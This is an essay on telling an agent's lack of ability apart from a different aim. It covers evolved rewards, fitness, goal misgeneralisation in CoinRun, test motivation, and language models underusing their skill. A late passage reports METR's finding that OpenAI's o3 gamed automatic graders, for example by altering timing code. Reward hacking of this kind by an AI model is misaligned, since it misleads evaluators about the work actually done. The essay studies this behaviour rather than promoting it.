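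*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) searched for rewards with genetic programming, which is more like evolution than a brute-force comparison of thousands of rewards. Genetic programming breeds small programs over many generations and keeps the ones that work best. Here, each program was a reward function for the hunger-and-thirst world. Using only the agent's hunger and thirst as inputs, the search found a reward that led to more food than the brute-force winner, partly because it wasn't restricted to a fixed list of values. The search also learned to ignore irrelevant inputs that Niekum added as distractions. An evaluator who scored the agents on food would see an improvement, but it would be in the reward they were born with.

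In both studies the researchers wrote down a fitness function. David Ackley and Michael Littman had run a simulation without one in 1991. Their creatures lived in a grid world with plants, trees, walls and carnivores, and reproduced when they had gathered enough energy. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One rated how good the creature's situation was and stayed fixed for life. The other chose its actions and learned to favor those that led to higher ratings. Populations that combined evolution with learning lasted longer than those with only one of the two.

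Here the inherited ratings are an explicit internal reward. A creature might inherit a network that rates being near carnivores as good. If it learned well, it would get better at finding carnivores, and its internal score would rise until one ate it. A slower learner with the same inherited ratings might live long enough to have offspring.

Other simulations tie reward much more closely to fitness. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026), the reward on each step is the agent's change in energy, plus a bonus for giving birth and minus a penalty of 0.5 for starving. But the agents learn only from the immediate result of each action. If an action uses energy now and makes a birth possible ten steps later, the learning rule gives that action no credit for the birth. So an agent rewarded for births can still learn to behave in ways that leave it with fewer offspring than it could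 have had.

Scoring agents by their own internal reward is even harder in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), where agents keep adjusting their rewards as their circumstances change. Reward totals from different times would measure success at different things, while survival is the only standard that stays the same throughout.

### Working out fitness from a predator's diet

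For a real animal, nobody can look up how much fitness a given reward is worth. Teichmann, Alonso and Broom (2015), in *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness*, try to calculate it for a predator whose prey may be poisonous. They assume that predator and prey have evolved together to a stable balance. If the predators took in more energy than they spent, their numbers would grow, and if they took in less, their numbers would shrink. In a stable population, therefore,

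$$R \;-\; \text{metabolic cost} \;-\; \text{cost of behaviour} = 0$$

where R is the total gain from eating prey, and behaviour includes hunting and reproducing. The unknown is r*, the value of a single prey animal before subtracting the harm its poison does. Leaving out the predator's age and the time it takes to handle prey, a simplified version is

$$r^{*} = \frac{\text{metabolic cost} + \text{cost of behaviour}}{\text{number of prey eaten}} + t^2$$

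where t is the strength of the poison and t² is the cost of eating it. If a predator eats 10 prey with t = 1, spends 5 units on metabolism and spends 25 on behaviour, then r* = 30/10 + 1 = 4. Prey must be worth more to the predator if they are rarer or more poisonous.

Teichmann and colleagues acknowledge that their r* is closer to an amount of energy than to a number of surviving offspring, and that the results don't hold for populations that swing widely. The assumption of balance causes a further problem for anyone evaluating intelligence. Suppose a clumsy predator uses 55 units on hunting for the same 10 prey. The formula gives r* = 60/10 + 1 = 7, so the model treats the prey as more nourishing, when the predator might just be bad at hunting. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem when it assumes that an agent behaves optimally. A model that assumes the predator breaks even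 can help explain its diet, but it can't show how well the predator hunts.

### Carrying out adaptations

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* defines adaptations as traits that exist today because they helped our ancestors solve recurrent problems. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that organisms behave as they do because they carry out such adaptations, and that it is a mistake to picture them as striving for fitness.

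They attribute the mistake to a similarity between natural selection and some mechanisms in the brain, which both involve feedback. Selection makes designs that reproduce more become more common, while the brain mechanisms steer an animal towards a state that the brain represents, such as being fed. People conclude from this similarity that the animal must be steering towards fitness.

The standard example is the human taste for sugar. The essay collection Read the Sequences describes human taste buds as adapted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but now operating in a world of cheap chocolate. The LessWrong page *adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds tracked fitness, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

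Tooby and Cosmides describe how humans seem to lose sexual interest in anyone they grew up with from infancy. For most of human history, those people were usually siblings, so this reduced inbreeding. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children who grew up together in small groups also avoided one another as partners later. Growing up together still triggered the avoidance, even though they had nothing to gain from it because they weren't related.

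Contraception is the clearest case for an evaluator because people who use it get an internal reward, the pleasure of sex, while deliberately avoiding offspring. Tooby and Cosmides observe that prosperous people in industrial countries have far fewer children than they could afford. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, average more than ten children per family, but their neighbours have shown little interest in having families that large.

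Robin Dunbar took the opposite view in 1988, suggesting that the variety of social systems within a species comes from one underlying rule, such as raising as many offspring to maturity as possible. Low birth rates might fit this rule if parents were investing in a few children who would give them many grandchildren. Tooby and Cosmides reply that anyone can rescue the rule by adding constraints until the behaviour looks adaptive. They prefer other researchers' hypothesis that women judge their resources partly by how many relatives live nearby. That cue would have worked for hunter-gatherers, but it could make a well-off woman in a city, with few relatives nearby, feel too poor to have another child.

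"Carrying out adaptations" and "maximising fitness" lead to different predictions about what an agent does when its usual means stop working. This answers a different objection, that the two may be descriptions of the same thing, just as Deep Blue only carries out instructions but can still be said to play to win. If an opponent blocks one line of attack, Deep Blue searches for another that leads to a win. But when contraception breaks the link between sex and children, most people don't look for another way to have as many children as possible. Fitness explains why people have the desires they do, but it predicts their behaviour in this situation badly.

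### The bacterium and the scientist

Under good conditions some bacteria divide every 20 minutes. After ten hours, or 30 divisions, one bacterium could have $2^{30}$ descendants, about a billion. A scientist who proves an important theorem but has no children has no descendants. If fitness is the measure of intelligence, the bacterium is more intelligent than the scientist, as Legg and Hutter's remark about bacteria suggested.

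Scoring the scientist and the bacterium on their own aims removes this result. The scientist wanted to prove the theorem and did. The bacterium may have no aim, in which case it has no internal score. If it is credited with the aim of moving towards sugar, it might do as well as the scientist when judged by its share of the gap, because that aim is easy. Many bacteria achieve it by swimming on when the sugar concentration rises and changing direction at random when it falls. A measure that accounts for a goal's difficulty, such as the one based on description length, would give the two different scores, since a very short program can follow the bacterium's rule.

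Fitness has the advantage of applying to both agents without anyone having to decide what they want. Its defenders could also argue that the comparison is unfair, and that a better version of the fitness score would give more sensible results.

### Scoring fitness in the ancestral environment

A better version would score an organism in the conditions that shaped it. For example, a taste for sugar raises fitness where sugar is scarce, and a lack of sexual interest in childhood companions raises it where those companions are mostly siblings. Tooby and Cosmides define the *environment of evolutionary adaptedness* as a statistical composite of the past environments that mattered to an adaptation, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they affected fitness. An evaluator could use those weights much as a robot's designer uses the probability that the robot will work in each place.

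It is unclear, though, who would take this test. An evaluator might imagine placing the adult scientist among hunter-gatherers 50,000 years ago, where she would probably do badly because she never learned to track animals or find water. Or the evaluator might imagine a baby with the same genes growing up there. The baby might do well, but she would never become the scientist, so the score would be a different person's.

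There is also no single ancestral environment. According to Tooby and Cosmides, the conditions that shaped the human eye differ from those that shaped language, because the two evolved at different times. And the score would not measure abilities with no ancestral counterpart, such as algebra.

An evaluator would also have to infer the past environment partly from the organism's adaptations, using eyes as evidence of light and immune systems as evidence of disease. A good score on a test inferred from the organism being tested is not very surprising. Tooby and Cosmides answer the charge of circularity by noting that each species has hundreds or thousands of adaptations, which give overlapping evidence about the same past. This is a good answer for reconstructing the past, but it helps less with scoring, because selection has already discarded the designs that would have failed.

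In any case, the bacterium would still win. Its ancestors divided quickly too.

### Scoring lineages

Another improvement would be to score designs instead of individuals. If a falling branch kills one of two genetically identical squirrels before it can breed, it would be odd to call that squirrel less fit than its twin. Tooby and Cosmides say that fitness is the outcome to expect from a design on average, so it belongs to the design and not to the individuals who carry it. The boxes experiment applies the same principle by averaging food over 200 environments.

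Scoring the lineage also means counting the extra children an agent helps its relatives raise. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a niece or nephew carries a quarter. If the scientist helps her sister raise four more children, those four count as much as two of the scientist's own. Biologists call this broader quantity *inclusive fitness*. The scientist's theorem does not count towards it.

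The main difficulty is that a score for a design can't distinguish between individuals who share it. Tooby and Cosmides argue that a complex adaptation can persist only if nearly everyone in the population has the genes for it, because it needs many genes working together and sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. On their view, the scientist and her neighbour have almost the same design. A lineage score might be useful for comparing humans with squirrels, but it would give two people nearly the same number even if one could solve problems the other couldn't.

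A high total also doesn't show which parts of a design work well. The human population grew from about five million to five billion in the ten thousand years before 1990. Tooby and Cosmides attribute the growth largely or entirely to better food production and public health. So humans score very well as a species, but most of their inherited mechanisms could be misfiring and no one could tell from the total. Tooby and Cosmides recommend measuring each mechanism by its special purpose instead, for example by checking whether hand-eye coordination lets people hit targets.

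### Counting only what an agent learns

The most promising repair is to subtract whatever an organism could do without learning:

$$\text{learning gain} = F_{\text{with learning}} - F_{\text{without learning}}$$

Here F is expected fitness, and the second term is calculated for an otherwise identical agent that never learns. The bacterium's billion descendants would then count for little, because it would have had nearly all of them without learning.

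In a simulation, an evaluator can calculate the gain exactly. For the forgetful bird, random movement is a reasonable baseline, since the bird moves at random when its reward gives it nothing to prefer. The gains below use the averages that Singh and colleagues report for lives of 10,000 steps:

| Bird's internal reward | Worms eaten | Worms at random | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 | 60.5 | −59.4 |
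| Mostly actions not taken recently | 408.7 | 60.5 | 348.2 |

Both birds learn and plan in the same way. One loses almost everything by learning and the other multiplies its food nearly sevenfold, so the gain still depends on the reward the bird was born with. To rank learning methods, an evaluator would have to give each one the reward that works best for it, as in the earlier comparison of foraging agents.

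An agent's baseline performance may also not show everything it inherited. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) used simulated natural selection to prepare neural networks for later training. The evolved networks at first performed about as well as unoptimised ones, but further training could quickly bring them to optimal performance. All of that improvement would count as learning gain, even though evolution had made the learning fast.

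Subtraction also gives low scores to agents that are born capable. A spider that builds a good web at its first attempt has almost no room to improve, so it scores lower than one that starts out hopeless and slowly becomes average. This is acceptable if intelligence means the ability to learn, but strange if it means the ability to achieve goals, because on Legg and Hutter's view it doesn't matter how an agent comes to succeed.

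Even with a perfect measure of learning gain, an evaluator using evolution's objective would credit the scientist for learning mathematics only if it led her to have more descendants. The evaluator could instead measure gains on her own aims, but that would be an internal score.

### Whether evolution has an objective

All these repairs treat fitness as a designer's objective, but nobody designed the squirrel. The page *adaptation executors* calls evolution "just a historical-statistical macrofact" about which ancestors reproduced. When a self-driving car drives on the shoulder, its designer can say that the programmed reward left something out, but no one is in a position to say this about the squirrel's reward. If squirrels had fewer offspring or died out, that would be another fact about which animals reproduced, not the failure of anyone's plan.

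This objection undermines the reason for caring about the score, though an evaluator can still calculate it. The optimal reward equation needs only a function that assigns a number to each life history, and the number of offspring will do. An engineer judges a robot by the food it brings back because the engineer wants food. A wild animal has no designer who wants it to be fit, so an evaluator who measures its intelligence by fitness has to give some other reason, and can't say that evolution was aiming at fitness.

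Biological function is one possible standard for judging an evolved agent. It requires no designer, but it tests whether something works properly rather than how intelligent it is. A heart that fails to pump blood is defective even though nobody designed it, because hearts exist today because past hearts pumped blood. Tooby and Cosmides rely on this idea when they say that adaptations solve problems. However, a healthy kidney also meets this standard completely without being intelligent.

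The objection is weaker where someone chose what would reproduce. A farmer who breeds sheepdogs and keeps the puppies that herd best has an objective and can reasonably judge a dog by it. So can Singh and colleagues, who decided that meals would count as fitness in the boxes experiment and remark that they could just as well have used births. In these cases, scoring an agent on fitness is scoring it on its designer's objective, and selection is the method used to build it. Ackley and Littman's creatures are closer to wild animals, since they reproduced without anyone scoring them. Their makers built the world and the rules for having offspring, but an evaluator who ranked the creatures by number of descendants would be the first to adopt that objective.

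## Telling lack of ability from a different aim

An agent with a low external score may be unable to do the task, or it may be pursuing a different aim. If it lacks the ability, it needs more training or a better design, but if it has a different aim, it may need only a different reward. The score fits both explanations, so the evaluator has to change the test and watch how the behaviour changes.

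### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and tries to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play it for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the networks on levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

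The agents still got past the monsters and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that in unfamiliar conditions the agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for in training. They distinguish it from a *capability failure*, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. In their conference slides, they illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the picture the agent receives.

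On the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end are the same achievement, so the external and internal scores are equal. They come apart only when the coin moves. These invented results for 1,000 test levels show how an evaluator could work out both:

| Outcome | Levels |
|---|---|
| Touches the coin, which ends the level | 590 |
| Reaches the end without touching the coin | 380 |
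| Dies or gets stuck | 30 |

The external score is 0.59. For the internal score, the evaluator has to set aside the 590 levels that the coin cut short. The agent reached the end in 380 of the other 410, which gives 0.93. (It would be better still to remove the coins and run all 1,000 levels again, since the 410 may not be typical.)

A baseline shows how little of the external score of 0.59 comes from seeking the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels, where it got the coin 59.13% of the time. A program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin often lies on the way. If perfect play would collect every coin, the trained agent closed only about 8% of the gap between random and perfect play (3.63 / 44.50). Armstrong and colleagues think even this advantage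 may come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one of their examples, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

Their result looks quite different from the original one, and one of the original researchers confirmed to them that the two teams had used different baselines. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed it slightly less often than that, so the coin may have had a small influence on where they went.

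When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies similar problems in simple grid worlds and varies the share of training levels that separate the two goals, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

### What the CoinRun agent was after

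"Reach the end" is only one description of the agent's learned goal. The agent might have been trying to run right or to reach the end wall, and on ordinary levels these look the same. Langosco and colleagues separated them by building levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept running right.

The network also contained a *critic*, a part that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. But when the wall was passable, the estimate peaked just before the agent went through. An evaluator who took the critic's estimates as the agent's own objective would therefore count going through the wall as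 a mistake, while one who inferred the objective from the agent's actions would count it as a success.

The agent may also have been unable to tell that the coin was there. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert program whenever it was uncertain, and ran each version on 1,000 levels. The agent mostly called the expert at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. The researchers then trained two controllers to decide when to call the expert. One received the game's image and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the image. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, apparently because it had learned to do so near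 ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

If they are right, a different aim only partly explains the agent's failure. The agent could run and jump but could not pick out the object it was supposed to collect, so it also lacked one of the abilities the task requires.

Whether such an agent counts as able to collect coins depends on the definition of ability. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) provisionally define a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training one from scratch. Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence that CoinRun agents meet this definition. Their company's method produced two guesses at what the reward had been for, and a person chose the right one. After 100,000 more training steps on that reward, compared with 200 million in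 the standard agent's training, their agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels and would turn back for one it had passed. But the method is proprietary, and the paper doesn't compare this extra training with the time a fresh agent would need.

### Signs of skill in a failing agent

Some failures take too much skill to be explained by a lack of ability. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from game to game. In training, a partner always knew the order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its past reward. Standing still would usually have earned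 0 or 1. A score far below chance is therefore evidence of skill, and scoring an agent by the absolute value of its result is based on the same idea.

Langosco and colleagues put the difference between organised and disorganised failure into a formula, building on earlier work by Orseau and others. Let τ be the path that an agent takes. The evaluator works out how probable that path would be for an agent pursuing some goal, and for a "device" that follows a fixed rule:

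$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

R ranges over possible goals, here the squares of a 20 × 20 grid, and d over rules that respond only to what is directly ahead. The weights η are the probabilities the evaluator assigns to each goal or rule in advance. If reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the larger of the two probabilities, the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. The formula gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking for paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. However, the researchers generated these paths to fit the two descriptions, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

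Consistent choices are another sign of an aim. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, 100 times each, and recorded which one it reached first. If an agent has stable preferences, a single number for each object should be enough to predict its choices:

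$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

When object A scores 1 point higher than the other object, the agent picks A about 73% of the time, and when A scores 2 points higher, the agent picks it 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The training had not required the agents to be consistent about pairs they had never seen.

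Evaluators would have trouble guessing from the training task alone whether an agent will follow shape or colour. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

### Paying people to try harder

A child who is bored by an intelligence test may get a low score without lacking the ability it measures. To estimate how much this matters, *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (2011), by Angela Lee Duckworth and colleagues, combined experiments that offered some people a reward for doing well. Bet On It's *What Is IQ* quotes the main result, that rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points, across 46 samples and 2,008 people. The gain was 0.96 standard deviations for people with below-average scores and 0.26 for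 those above average. Marginal Revolution's *Motivation and IQ, incentives matter* (2011), a blog post about the paper, took this as a sign that IQ scores partly measure conscientiousness.

Duckworth and colleagues retracted the paper in May 2025. Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) explains that their data included a 1978 study by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist found by US investigators to have fabricated results in other work. Without that study, the average effect was smaller but still statistically significant. The greater problem was publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often. Only one of four tests had detected it in 2011, but all four found strong evidence of it in the corrected data. The retraction notice gives an adjusted effect of 0.16 standard deviations, about 2.4 IQ points,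 with a margin of error that includes zero. The paper's other part, which followed people over time, did not depend on Breuning's data.

Later experiments also suggest that payment has a small effect on scores. *Is Trying Harder Enough?* (Bates, 2025) reports that trials Bates and Gignac published in 2022 found an effect of 0.17, with no sign that larger payments did more. *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort* reports that paying 99 adult volunteers raised their self-reported effort but had no significant effect on their scores.

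Asking people how hard they tried can mislead. In one of Bates's studies, test scores were related to the effort people reported afterward, but not to the effort they had promised beforehand. People who find a test easy may conclude that they worked well, in which case the score influences the reported effort rather than the other way around.

Bates therefore measured intended effort before the test and assigned payments at random. If payment affects scores only through effort, then

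$$\text{effect of effort on score} = \frac{\text{change in score caused by payment}}{\text{change in effort caused by payment}}$$

In one experiment, 500 adults took a paper-folding test, and half of them were then offered £2 for improving by at least one item on a second version. The offer raised intended effort, but the estimated effect of effort on scores was close to zero (0.04). A repeat with 1,237 people gave an estimate of 0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.62.

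That interval is wide because payment changed effort only a little, and dividing by such a small change magnifies any error. The results make it hard to believe that the effect is as large as the retracted paper reported, but they don't show that effort is irrelevant. Bates's participants had also volunteered, and may already have been trying. Bet On It recalls the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people try hard on IQ tests out of pride. We can't learn much about the effect of motivation by paying people who are already motivated, and it would be unwise to apply these results to a child who refuses to attempt the test.

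### Hungry rats and full ones

Animal researchers design their experiments to check whether a rat that fails a task was trying. They make sure the animal is hungry and will eat the food on offer, and they give it an easier task with the same reward. In a common test of memory, a rat has to remember where a platform is hidden under cloudy water. If it fails, the researchers let it swim to a platform it can see. A rat that swims straight there wants to get out of the water and is able to swim, so its failure to find the hidden platform probably has to do with memory.

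Another check is to feed a rat as much as it wants of the food it has been working for, then see whether it keeps pressing the lever. If it presses less, it was probably working for the food. If it presses just as often, the pressing may have become a habit. Researchers can also increase the number of presses required for each reward, from one to two, then four and so on, until the animal gives up. The point where it stops measures how much it wants the reward.

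Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik showed in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930) that missing motivation can hide ability. One group of rats found food at the end of a maze every day and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. A second group found no food for ten days and improved only slightly. When food appeared on the eleventh day, the second group's errors fell almost at once to about the level of the first. The second group had been learning the maze all along but had little reason to take the shortest route until there was food at the end.

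### Language models with ability to spare

A language model may score below its ability when its aims differ from the tester's. Tom Everitt and colleagues measured this kind of shortfall in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by testing models on the parts of a task and then on the whole task.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement was off by about 10%, so a good estimate required several. To find out how accurately the model could measure, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the tower it would build if it measured as accurately during the full task, and compared that tower with the one it actually built.

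Suppose a model has five blocks with heights between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two make 17.5 cm. If the model measures well enough to reach 17.3 cm but builds a tower of 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or about 0.65, which means it has used about two thirds of its relevant ability.

Most of the models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. The length of the conversation did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered them. Even with encouragement, its results stayed far below what its measuring ability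 allowed.

These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, though the method still applies. The method assumes the model understands how the parts fit together, and the transcripts suggest that it nearly always did. The researchers also point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early may be succeeding at that aim.

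A model can also get a high score from an automatic grader without doing the task as intended, for example by altering the program that times its code. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the grading in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, where it could often see the scoring code, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. By 2026, as described earlier, Højmark and colleagues had found that later versions of o3 were more inclined to do whatever they believed the grader rewarded.

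In these cases the recorded score is too high as a measure of how well the model met the designer's objective. When the evaluator marks the exploited runs as failures, the corrected score is low, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the work. To find out, the evaluator has to close the loophole and run the task again.

### Retesting a low scorer

These cases suggest four tests for an agent with a low external score:

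| Test | Result that suggests lack of ability | Result that suggests a different aim |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a baseline | Close to chance on every objective tried | Close to chance or below it on the task, far above it on something else |
| Change the incentive | Effort rises but the score doesn't | The score rises |
| Make the two objectives agree, then conflict | Low score both times | High score when they agree, low when they conflict |
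| Retrain briefly on the task | Learns no faster than a fresh copy | Learns much faster than a fresh copy |

The baseline should have the same body and opportunities as the agent but not pursue the task. The program that always moves right in CoinRun is a good example, since a baseline that presses buttons at random would have made 59% look like an achievement.

A new incentive is informative only if it affects the agent. Bates checked that payment had raised effort before drawing any conclusion from the scores. An evaluator can give a robot a new incentive by changing its internal reward, and a language model by changing its instructions or what it believes about its grader. If the agent's behaviour does not change at all, the test has failed, and the result does not show that the agent lacks ability.

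A test should make the two objectives require clearly different behavior. Moving the coin to a random place left it on the rightward route in more than half of the levels, which made the agent look better at collecting coins than it was. A coin that the agent can reach only by turning back would separate the two aims more clearly. Running a test for longer than the training games can also create a conflict. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in games of 25 steps, where it gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields protected the agent, and at least one monster was nearly always present during those 25 steps. In games of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem.

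Retraining is the hardest of the four to interpret, because it can create an ability as well as reveal one. The fresh copy controls for this. If it learns the task just as fast, the original agent had no hidden advantage. Old aims can also survive retraining. Brown and Young trained agents to seek one object for 3 million steps and then another for 3 million more, and the agents still valued features of the first object. An agent that relearns slowly may therefore have the ability but still prefer something else.

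The tests can disagree, and often lack of ability and a different aim each explain part of the shortfall. An evaluator should then report how much each one explains.

### A report on the food-collecting robot

The following sample report on the robot uses figures from earlier examples and some new invented ones. The robot picks up any food it passes and drops it when it reaches a tray. Normally the only tray is at the entrance.

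| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Designer's objective | Share of a building's 20 items of food brought to the tray in a day |
| Environments | 10 office buildings with 100 places each, 30 days in each building |
| Baseline | Same body moving at random: 0.04 of the food, 0.40 of the places |
| Best available | 0.90 of the food, or all of the places |
| External score | 0.10, which closes 7% of the gap between baseline and best |
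| Internal score | 0.95 of the places, which closes 92% of the gap |
| Internal objective, from the code | One point for each new place |
| Internal objective, from behaviour | Chose an empty new room over a familiar room with food in 93 of 100 trials |
| Objectives agree: a tray in every room | 0.70 of the food, against 0.15 for random movement |
| Changed incentive: a point added for each item delivered | 0.45 of the food |
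| Brief retraining with that incentive | Reached 0.45 after 40 attempts, against 200 for a fresh copy |

The robot's code and its choice between rooms both indicate that it is pursuing new places, so the internal score is based on the robot's behavior as well as the engineer's reading of the program. When exploring happens to take it past a tray, the robot also collects far more food than it would by moving at random.

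The best program brings back 18 items and the robot brings back 2, a shortfall of 16. Changing the incentive raises the robot's total to 9, so its aim accounts for at least 7 of those 16. The other 9 could be due to lack of ability, or to the points it still gets for exploring. With a tray in every room it delivered 14 items, so it can evidently find food, pick it up and put it down. The extra trays spared it the journey back to the entrance. The engineer should next reward the robot only for returning to the entrance, with no food involved, and see whether it can find the way.
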